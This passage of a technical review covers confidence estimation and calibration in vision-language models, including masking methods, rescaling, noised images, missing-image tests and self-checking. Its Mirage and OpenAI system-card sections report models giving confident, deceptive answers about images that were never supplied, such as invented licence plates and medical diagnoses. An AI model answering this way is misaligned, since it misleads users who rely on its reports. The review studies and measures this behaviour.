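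The actual results on ViLP show the same trade-off. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on pictures that fit expectations and 0.48 on pictures that contradict them. The masking term alone scored 0.61 on the first group and 0.75 on the second, while VAUQ, which combines the two measures, scored 0.84 and 0.70. On all the pictures together, VAUQ scored 0.77, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.56 for stated confidence. VAUQ took 0.7 seconds per question, making it about ten times faster than semantic entropy.

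VAUQ helped the same model much less on the three other datasets, which aren't designed to catch reliance on language priors. It beat the best rival method by two to three points on two of them and scored slightly lower on the third. One of these datasets marks the region that contains the evidence, so Park and colleagues could check whether the choice of mask matters. Masking the marked region gave an AUROC of 0.786, masking the region that VAUQ chose gave 0.778, and removing the whole image gave 0.752. Removing the whole image therefore provides most of the benefit.

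Wang and colleagues also tested VAUQ in *VLM-UQBench*. It separated flawed photos from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the same entropy without masking, a difference well within the margin of error. Separating photos this way is a different task from sorting right answers from wrong ones, but the result is consistent with VAUQ helping mainly when the image and the prior disagree.

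VAUQ needs access to the model's probabilities and attention, so it can't be used with most closed models. Park and colleagues used held-out examples to choose α and the mask size for each dataset, although settings from one dataset worked nearly as well on another.

Masking is misleading when a model attends to the right part of the image but misreads it. If the model calls a navy cap black, hiding the cap may still raise the entropy sharply, making the wrong answer look well founded. Park and colleagues show an example in which the model's attention covered the relevant part of the image and the answer was still wrong. Masking can also underrate a correct reading, such as "The banana is yellow," when the prior agrees with it.

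### Which signal sorts best

The best signal depends on the task and on whether the model reasons in writing before answering. Welch and colleagues compared three of the five signals on Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, first for the instruct model answering directly and then for the thinking model.

| Task | Answer probability | Yes/no question | Agreement of ten answers |
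|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a pet's breed | 0.71 → 0.12 | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| Picture plus general knowledge | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| College-level questions (MMMU-Pro) | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.46 |
| Mathematics with figures | 0.43 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.77 |

For direct answers, the probability of the words is the best signal or close to it on every task, and it needs no extra computation. After long reasoning it becomes unreliable on most tasks, and agreement is the best signal on every task except naming pet breeds. Welch and colleagues conclude that agreement is robust under reasoning. That is true for the mathematics and college-level questions, where different chains of thought can go wrong in different ways, but agreement lost more than half its value on naming breeds, the one purely visual task. Reasoning also made the other two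 signals worse on that task and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.2%, so it was better to have the model name the breed straight away.

Dang and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the probability they gave the answer's letter on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMBench, a set of general questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 with the letter's probability and 0.46 with its stated confidence. GPT-4o had 0.91 and 0.70. On the harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better for some models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.57 with the letter's probability and 0.72 with its stated confidence, and InternVL3.5-8B, another open model, had 0.50 and 0.70.

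### Rescaling the numbers afterwards

A developer with some labelled answers can correct a model's confidence without touching the model. The usual tool, Platt scaling, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers:

new confidence = σ(a · old confidence + d)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If answers with a stated 95% are right only 60% of the time, the curve learns to turn 95% into something near 60%.

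Byun and colleagues measured the confidence of eight models from three open families on questions about radiology images. All eight were overconfident, and larger models were not better calibrated. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, while confidence, measured by agreement among 20 samples, rose from 86% to 95%. More sophisticated ways of asking models for their confidence helped little, but Platt scaling helped a great deal. For the stated confidence of the mid-sized models, it reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with a fixed set of answers. A stricter version of ECE, which puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, fell from 0.418 to 0.100 on open-ended questions.

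Scaling didn't change AUROC. For Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on open-ended questions, it was 0.710 both before and after. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, and as long as a is positive, the curve always rises and the ranking stays the same. If a model's stated confidence contains no information, the fitted curve is nearly flat and gives every answer a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy, as with Model A in the previous section.

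Changing the order takes a second source of information. Byun and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one, and computed a hallucination score h from how the meanings of the answers were distributed. They then fitted

new confidence = σ(a · old confidence + b · h + d)

The method can now give very different scores to two answers with the same stated confidence. On open-ended questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B. The gains were small or absent on questions with a fixed set of answers. The method requires 20 extra answers per question.

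Dang and colleagues looked for the second source within a single answer. Their method combines five measures: the probability of the chosen letter, the model's stated confidence in it, how closely those two agree, how far the first choice leads the second, and the entropy across all the options. It fits a non-negative weight to each, then shifts all the results so that average confidence matches accuracy.

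Combining the two worked very well for calibration. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B had an ECE of 0.51 with the letter's probability and 0.42 with its stated confidence, and the combination lowered it to 0.02. But the combined score had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence alone. The letter's probability was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on that benchmark, so including it apparently made the combined score worse at this. A developer deciding which of those answers to pass to a person would have done better to rescale and use only the stated confidence.

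## Why confidence stays high when the image is poor or missing

Rescaling a model's confidence works only when new images resemble the labelled images used to fit the rescaling. If a model reports the same confidence for a blurred photo as for a sharp one, the rescaled confidence will also be the same for both, however often the model misreads blurred photos. In Ferdous's food test, stated confidence hardly changed even when photos were severely darkened.

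### Adding noise to the part that matters

Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), looked for the same problem in the probabilities that models assign to the words they output. They added increasing amounts of noise to the part of an image containing the key evidence, and recorded accuracy and confidence at each level. Accuracy fell sharply, while average confidence stayed almost level.

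Their measure of confidence is unusual. For each token the model writes, they take the k most probable candidates, average the logarithms of their probabilities and reverse the sign:

token confidence = −(1/k) · Σᵢ log pᵢ

The confidence of the whole reply is the average over its tokens. With k = 2, if a token's top two candidates have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, its confidence is −½(ln 0.98 + ln 0.01), or about 2.31. If they have 0.5 each, it is 0.69. The sharper distribution gets the higher value because the runner-up's probability is close to zero, so its logarithm is very negative. This pattern fails if the model spreads its probability over far more than k words. Du and colleagues write in one sentence that a lower value means a sharper distribution, but that holds only for k = 1. Everywhere else they treat higher values as more confident, and one of their examples labels 15.2 as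 low and 17.3 as high.

The paper plots the fall in accuracy as a curve without giving figures in the text, but it does report how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence changed on MathVision. Adding noise lowered it by 0.32, and covering part of the image lowered it by 0.24. Changing the viewpoint or turning the image into a mosaic raised it by about 0.1. These changes are small compared with the two points that separate "low" from "high" in the paper's example.

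The same figures are weaker evidence that accuracy falls sharply. If an overconfident model's accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises by the same amount. On MathVision, noise raised the ECE by less than two points, but the model solved only 23% of the problems from clean images, so it had little accuracy to lose. The steep curve probably comes from heavier noise or easier questions.

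Averaging over the whole reply may also make confidence look steadier than it is. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and only five of them depend on the picture. If noise cuts the confidence of those five by 8 points each, the average falls by only 0.2 points. A drop of 0.32 could therefore mean that confidence hardly changed anywhere, or that it fell sharply on the few tokens that depend on the picture.

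### Training on clean and noised pairs

Du and colleagues tried to make confidence respond to the image through reinforcement learning. They picked 1,936 questions from a pool of 11,764 and made a noised copy of each image, using the attention of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, to decide where the noise should go. During training, the model answers each question several times from the clean image and several times from the noised one. Besides a point for a correct answer and a reward for proper formatting, each clean-image answer earns

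α · tanh(β · (C − C′)) + (2R − 1) · c

Here C is the model's confidence with the clean image, C′ is its confidence with the noised one, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is C on a normalized scale. The first term rewards the model for being more confident about the clean image than the noised one. Because tanh levels off, very large gaps add little extra reward. The second term adds c when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

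The table shows the results on MathVision, before and after training.

| Image | Change in confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.646 → 0.622 | 0.548 → 0.594 |
| Noise | −0.32 → −1.39 | 0.662 → 0.638 | 0.600 → 0.602 |
| Part covered | −0.24 → −1.13 | 0.662 → 0.651 | 0.539 → 0.563 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 → −1.29 | 0.650 → 0.642 | 0.552 → 0.573 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 → −0.86 | 0.654 → 0.631 | 0.600 → 0.617 |

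After training, confidence falls when the image gets worse, including in ways the model did not train on. Du and colleagues conclude that the model learns when visual evidence is insufficient, but the ECE and AUROC columns don't support that. An ECE of 0.62 is still very poor, and training also raised accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4%, which alone could account for all of the improvement in ECE on clean images. With noise, AUROC didn't change. A bigger drop in confidence is good only if accuracy drops too, and it may not drop when the viewpoint changes, because a new viewpoint doesn't necessarily hide anything.

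Part of the trouble is the reward. If c runs from 0 to 1 and an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected value of the last term is

p · c − (1 − p) · c = (2p − 1) · c

If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected reward is 0.4c, which is largest when c is 1. For p = 0.4 it is −0.2c, which is largest when c is 0. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting full confidence when p is above 0.5 and zero confidence when p is below 0.5. This reward can help a model sort its answers, but it doesn't teach the model to report 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. The expected Brier score, by contrast, is best when c equals p.

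Training also adjusted the model only on its answers to clean images. A model can widen the gap between its confidence on clean images (C) and on noised ones (C′) by raising C without lowering C′. Du and colleagues report the gap but not C and C′ separately, so it is unclear whether the model became less confident about noised images.

They then used the confidence scores to improve answers. The model answers a question eight times, and each answer gets a vote weighted by its confidence. An "expert", Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, adds its own probabilities for the candidate answers. It also writes a critique, which the model uses to try again, and the new answer gets another vote. The last vote goes to an answer produced by contrasting the clean image i with a noised copy i′:

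score(y) = (1 + α) · log P(y | i, q) − α · log P(y | i′, q)

Suppose α is 0.5 and "black" has a probability of 0.6 with either image, while "navy" has 0.3 with the clean image and 0.05 with the noised one. "Black" scores −0.51 and "navy" −0.31, so "navy" wins because its probability depends more on the picture.

On MathVision, accuracy was 26.4% with training alone, 38.0% with the voting procedure alone and 42.4% with both. Du and colleagues call this a "free lunch" from calibrated confidence, but most of the gain came from Gemini. In the supplement to *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, an ordinary majority vote averages 55.4% over four benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the voting procedure with Gemini as the expert and 57.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The untrained model's own confidence was of little use for voting, as expected from an AUROC so close to 0.5. DeepConf, an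 earlier method that relies on such confidence scores, beat a majority vote on only one of the four benchmarks.

### Removing the image altogether

A noised image may still contain some evidence, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with no image at all. Its question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions that presuppose a picture, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and paintings. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted one as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

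The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd, though neither existed. When asked to name a celestial object, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. When Asadi and colleagues added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The same models detected the missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps than through the developers' interface, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as 1 removed that advantage.

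Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images but with the same false line saying one was attached. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma that would need urgent attention. Its diagnoses also varied from run to run, so comparing repeated answers might have revealed the problem despite the confident wording.

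This is strong evidence that fluent, assured wording doesn't depend on having an image. It doesn't measure calibration, because Asadi and colleagues never asked for a confidence figure, and a reply that expresses no doubt is not the same as a stated confidence of 95%. The false line about an attachment also gave the model some reason to assume there was a picture. The plain Phantom-0 questions had no such line, although a few included an instruction to answer from the image.

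### Scoring well without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the pictures and videos removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The table gives accuracy with and without images on three of the benchmarks. The figures without images are calculated from the number of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report.

| | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
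|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 47.9% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 61.5% → 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 49.6% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 63.5% → 44.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 44.6% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% | 20% |

By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy without images. Two of its results here contradict Asadi and colleagues' statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and 36.7 points higher with them.

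The share of accuracy kept without images is also a harsh measure, because random guessing alone preserves some accuracy. A model that scores 76% with pictures on four-option questions would keep a third of that by guessing. On VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The benchmark prompts also required an answer. In the multiple-choice tests, the prompts included the instruction that the model "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model could have noticed that the picture was missing and still picked an option.

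These scores do show that many of the questions can be partly answered from their text alone. Asadi and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had been trained on the benchmark's questions and could learn patterns in their wording. The result shows that ReXVQA is a poor test of vision, but the other models may well have used the X-rays.

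Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, both with and without an added sentence saying that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the added sentence on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse with it in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers infer that a model works in two modes, and that when it proceeds as if it had a picture, it can exploit hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. Other explanations are possible, and the test covered only one model. The added sentence also asked GPT-5.1 to write out its reasons, which could itself have changed the answers.

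Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark in the table. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Some fall was inevitable because the cleaning also removes easy questions. But a score below chance suggests that the wording of the remaining questions often favoured a wrong answer, and that GPT-5.1 chose it despite having the image.

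### Looking for the difference inside the model

The worrying case for an ordinary user is a model that has the picture but answers without using it. The reply looks the same as one based on the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's internal states differ between the two cases.

They needed examples of replies that used the picture and replies that ignored it, but no one can directly see which are which, so they ran each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the reply "mirage-like". If, without the image, it said it couldn't answer, they labelled it "non-mirage-like". They set aside cases where the model answered both times but differently. To keep the wording of the questions from revealing the label, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times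 and looked for pairs where slightly rewording a question about the same image changed the label.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. They tested two models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, always with the image present. Guessing would score 50%. On the main internal state passed between layers, the probes scored between 65% and 75% for Ovis and between 57% and 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies usually did worse, but on the MedXpertQA questions it nearly matched the probe for Ovis, scoring 66.7% against 68.0%.

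Another probe looked at how the activations changed when the image was added. It scored 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, and between 71% and 91% on the other two benchmarks. These scores may be partly a result of the test's design, because the labels come from comparing replies with and without the image, and the probe's inputs come from comparing activations in the same way. If those inputs include the activations from a reply such as "I cannot see an image", the labels are easy to predict. The probe also requires running the model a second time without the image, and anyone who does that can compare the two answers directly.

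So the model contains some readable trace, but the probe that needs only a single run is not yet accurate enough to serve as an alarm. The labels are also rough because, like masking, they underrate a correct reading that the prior agrees with. "The banana is yellow" would usually count as mirage-like, even when the model read the color from the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the same outward behaviour has two causes. Sometimes the text is enough to answer the question and the model ignores the image. At other times, they propose, the question triggers internal states like those an image would produce, though nothing in the actual image supports them. Their evidence is a measure of how much the question helps Ovis find the right answer a*:

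log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

On MMMU-Pro, the question text typically makes the right answer 3.3 times as likely (an average score of 1.20). On VQA-RAD, it makes the right answer about a third less likely (an average of −0.41), yet the model still gives mirage-like replies. This doesn't prove that the model forms false visual content, because text that doesn't help can still push a model towards a confident wrong answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and note that testing it would require altering the model's internal states.

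### Missing-image tests at OpenAI

Developers can train models to admit that an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes training tasks that lacked important content, such as the image a question refers to. OpenAI rewarded replies that admitted the problem. It then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. It classed 9% of the replies from GPT-5's thinking version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier o3.

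That 9% is hard to reconcile with the rate of over 60% that Asadi and colleagues found across models including GPT-5. The tests used different questions, judges and settings, and OpenAI's test closely resembled its training tasks. The behaviour may depend heavily on the kind of picture that is missing and how the user asks.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released four months later with GPT-5.2, reported the chart test under strict and lenient output requirements. When the requirements were strict, such as replying with only an integer, GPT-5.2's thinking version gave a deceptive reply 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With lenient requirements, the rates were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI explains that the model put following instructions ahead of abstaining. That accounts for the difference between 54% and 88.8%, since a reply containing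 only an integer can't mention that the chart is missing, but not for the rise from 34.1% to 54% between models.

OpenAI has since changed its tests, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from conversations that resemble ordinary use. In OpenAI's health tests, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was weaker when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related test in which a search tool was missing instead of an image. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging, but an unavailable tool is a different kind of gap from an unreadable image.

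### What keeps the confidence up

Language priors are the most natural explanation for the results with noise. If the question and the model's own earlier words already make the next word likely, a worse picture has little effect on its probability. Priors can supply the form of a reply about a particular licence plate, though not the plate's number, because questions about pictures in the training data mostly come with the pictures and are followed by a description. Asadi and colleagues suggest that because training rewards predicting the right words, models learn to ignore the image whenever the text makes those words easier to predict. They haven't tested this against the models' internal workings.

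Some of the confidence may also be justified, because many questions can be guessed without the image. GPT-5.1 got 47.9% of MMMU-Pro right without images, so a calibrated model with that accuracy would report about 48% confidence, not zero. Guessing helps to explain the benchmark scores, but not the descriptions in Phantom-0, where there was no image for a description to match. It also doesn't justify Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average confidence on MathVision, which was probably near 88%, given its 23% accuracy and ECE of 0.65.

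The remaining explanation is that training rewards models for answering. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, then answering is never worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, a model with a 48% chance of being right would do better to abstain. OpenAI acknowledges in the *GPT-5 System Card* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident, because successful attempts earn a high reward even when the model's reasoning was uncertain. Ben-Levi and colleagues also suspect that the reward is the cause, but they did not test this. The fall from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5, after OpenAI began rewarding admissions, is the best evidence for this explanation, although the two models differed in many other ways.

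Missing images and poor ones may need different remedies, because a missing image is much easier to detect. When a user forgets to attach a photo, the model receives no visual tokens. A blurred photo produces as many tokens as a sharp one of the same size, so the model has to infer the poor quality from the tokens' values. A model could therefore learn to report missing images without becoming less confident about blurred ones.

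## The argument for self-checking, and whether checking is easier than seeing

A model may not need to recognise a bad photo in advance if it can test its own claims afterwards. It could say that a cap is black, look again, and lower its confidence if the second look disagrees. The argument that this would produce calibrated perception has four premises:

1. Checking a visual claim is easier than producing it.
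2. The check consults the image.
3. The errors of the check differ from those of the first look.
4. The model's confidence follows the result of the check.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 visual claims and 900 are true. It checks them all, and the check rejects half of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Of the 860 claims that pass, 810 are true (94%). Of the 140 that fail, 90 are true (64%). If the model reports 94% confidence in claims that pass and 64% in claims that fail, it is calibrated, and its confidence also helps to separate true claims from false ones, which a constant 90% would not. In symbols, let a be the share of claims that are true, d the share of false claims that the check rejects and f the share of true claims that it rejects. Then

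P(true | pass) = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

This is higher than a whenever d is greater than f.

A check that doesn't consult the image can reject only claims that sound implausible. If the check repeats the errors of the first look, it passes the claims it should reject, and d falls towards zero. If the model's confidence doesn't change with the result, the user learns nothing from the check. Confidence also has to change by the right amount, which depends on d and f, and a model has no obvious way to estimate either.

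The argument does not strictly need the premise that checking is easier than seeing. A second look that was no more accurate than the first would still be informative if it made mistakes on different photos. But the premise is the main reason to expect a model that has just misread a photo to do better when it checks.

### Where checking has an advantage

The idea comes from tasks like algebra, where solving an equation may take many steps but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested text-only models on an extreme case, logic puzzles called SAT, which require setting each variable to true or false so that a formula comes out true. Each model then revisited its answer without outside help. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, as it corrected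 about 74% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, where answers are harder to check, it corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 38% of its right ones. The multiple-choice procedure also included a written critique, so ease of checking may not explain the whole difference.

Visual claims vary in how much easier they are to check than to generate. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish a computational gap between generating and verifying, as in SAT, from a factual gap, as between recalling a name and recognising it. Finding a red cap in a crowded shop requires a search, but checking "there is a red cap on the top shelf" requires looking at only one shelf, which is close to a computational gap. Answering "Is there a clock in the picture?" is more like recognising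 a name. But to check "there are five black caps", a model has to count the caps again, and the proposed answer makes the counting no easier. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical images, where a proposed answer supplies a hypothesis but not necessarily the visual evidence to test it.

A model that recognizes a correct answer may also accept an incorrect one. Davidson and colleagues trained text models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When further training changed the fact, the models produced the new version but confirmed both versions. A "yes" to "Is the cap black?" is therefore weak evidence unless the model would say "no" to "Is the cap navy?"

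### Asking about one object at a time

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a gap between what a model writes when describing an image and what it recognizes when asked directly. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 everyday photographs and used the dataset's labels to find the objects it had invented. For each one, they asked the same model a question such as "Is there a clock in the image?" and deleted the object if the model said no. The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 49% to 36%, and invented objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned.

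These figures imply that the model rejected about 39% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the other 61%. They don't measure how well the check would work in practice, because Chen and colleagues asked only about objects they already knew to be absent, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. A usable check has to cover every object the model mentions. If the model mentioned 1,000 objects and had invented 143 of them, the check would remove about 55 of the invented ones. It would remove just as many real objects if it wrongly rejected only 6.4% of them.

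Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of that error rate in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*. They tested the same model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, half of which are present in the image. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that the model failed to confirm about 26% of the objects that were there. The rate is probably lower for objects that a model has chosen to mention, since those tend to be easier to see. The model also wrongly confirmed between 7% and 15% of the absent objects, depending on how they were chosen. That is far below the 61% for objects it had invented itself, so the check seems weakest on the errors it is supposed to catch.

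Chen and colleagues then used the check as a training signal. They combined it with a second score that dropped to zero if a description mentioned any object missing from the dataset's labels. One round of training with both signals cut the share of descriptions with invented objects from 49% to 32%. With the model's own check alone, the share was 45.6%, so most of the gain depended on the labels. The paper's title mentions "calibration", but these results concern invented objects, not confidence.

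Liu and colleagues came closer to a full test, because they checked both true and false claims. A Claude model that never sees the image splits a description into small yes-or-no questions and rewords each one several times. The vision-language model answers every version, and Claude revises the description to fit the answers. The table shows the results on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, when agreement among the answers to the reworded versions decided the final answer to each question.

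| | Invented share of objects mentioned | Share of real objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7% → 6.5% | 51.1% → 48.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 11.3% → 7.6% | 61.9% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7% → 5.3% | 63.3% → 61.9% |

If the number of real objects mentioned fell in proportion to coverage, the revision removed about half of LLaVA's invented objects and 5% of its real ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it removed about 24% and 2%. The check therefore separates invented objects from real ones, which is the best evidence here that small questions are easier than open description. But the most accurate of the three models invented so few objects that, by the same estimate, the revision removed slightly more real objects than invented ones. That may still be a good trade, since leaving out an object usually does less harm than inventing one.

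When a user's question is already a simple yes-or-no question, the method can't break it down further, so it only rephrases it. Rephrasing raised LLaVA's accuracy on the hardest POPE questions from 79.6% to about 85%, but lowered CogVLM2's accuracy on the easiest ones from 88.5% to between 86% and 87.4%. Part of the effect is a change in how often the models answer "yes". On HallusionBench, a test built around misleading images, CogVLM2 answered "yes" 17 percentage points too often before rephrasing and 7 or 8 points too rarely after it.

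### Checking a classifier's guess

Vision-language models are worse than specialised classifiers at sorting photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard recognition test. An, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, found that these models can still improve a classifier's answers by checking them. The classifier makes five ranked guesses. The vision-language model checks the first by answering a question such as "Does the picture have a bathing cap?" and moves to the next guess unless the answer is yes.

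On photos where the classifier ResNet-50 gave its top guess a probability below 0.5, checks by LLaVA-1.6-34B raised accuracy from 33.0% to 40.4%. When LLaVA-1.6-34B checked every photo, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.9%, and with the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B it fell to 74.4%.

So a system that is poor at naming things can still help check names. However, this isn't quite self-checking, because another system supplied both the guesses and the alternatives. The case closest to self-checking used guesses from CLIP, LLaVA-1.6's own vision encoder, and accuracy on the uncertain photos rose from 38.2% to 41.7%.

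The checking model may also help more through general knowledge than by seeing the image better. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photo "bathing cap". GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, rejected the label because the man in the cap seemed to be wearing a uniform and the setting was not aquatic. The rejection was correct but relied on the same kind of expectation that makes models count two legs on a three-legged peacock. The same reasoning would wrongly reject the label if a man in uniform really were wearing a bathing cap.

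### Choosing between finished solutions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, compared self-verification with majority voting. They used 754 questions from GeoQA, a set of geometry questions with figures, to test Qwen2-VL-2B and five models with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each model wrote four solutions to each question. Majority voting selected the most common answer. For self-verification, the model read its four solutions and chose the best, either with the figure or without it.

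| | Single answer | Majority vote | Own choice, with figure | Own choice, without figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.0% | 16.3% | 15.6% |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 30.2% | 28.9% | 28.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% | 43.9% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 46.4% | 27.5% | 31.6% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 52.1% | 44.3% | 46.2% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 61.9% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

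Voting did better than self-verification for four of the six models. Self-verification did better for R1-VL-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B, but by only three and two questions, respectively. For the five reasoning models, voting did better in every comparison with eight solutions and in every comparison on MathVista, a broader set of mathematical questions about images.

This is good evidence that voting is the better way to use several answers. It is weaker evidence about whether checking is easier than producing, because voting draws on all four solutions and so is a strong baseline. Compared with a single answer, which is a fairer baseline, self-verification helped three models and hurt three. The large losses for the VLAA-Thinker models may not reflect poor judgement. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute them to a tendency to solve the problem again instead of judging the solutions. The test also doesn't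 isolate visual claims, because the solutions could go wrong in their algebra as well as in reading the figure.

Wu, Li and colleagues also conclude that the models don't use the image properly when they verify, since some chose better without it. But on the geometry questions, withholding the figure clearly helped only the two VLAA-Thinker models. On MathVista with four solutions, withholding the image raised R1-VL-7B's score by 4.5 points but lowered VLAA-Thinker-7B's by 7.3, so VLAA-Thinker-7B must have been using the image there.

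### When the claim is about what the image shows

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 24 models find errors in step-by-step answers about images, most of them written by other models. The benchmark scores perception and reasoning tasks separately. Each score combines how well a model spots wrong answers, spots wrong steps and explains what is wrong with them. GPT-4o scored 55.7 on reasoning and 46.8 on perception, and InternVL2-26B, an open model, scored 31.2 and 15.0. Human experts, by contrast, did better on perception (88.5) than on reasoning (84.6). People find it easy to look again, which may be why the premise that checking is easier than seeing sounds natural.

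Breaking the check into parts helped here too. Wu, Ding and colleagues had models turn each step into small questions and answer them from the image, which raised GPT-4o's perception score to 54.2 and InternVL2-26B's to 37.2.

But a weak model may not write useful questions. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, had Qwen2.5-VL-3B write its own check questions and reconsider its answer if the check failed. On general questions about photos, final accuracy was 51.7% with one check question, 50.6% with two and 50.2% with three. The wording of the check mattered more than the number of questions, so results from a single prompt are a poor guide to how well a model can check. Five versions of a direct yes-or-no check gave final accuracies between 47.2% and 52.4% on the photo questions, although they differed by less than a point on science questions.

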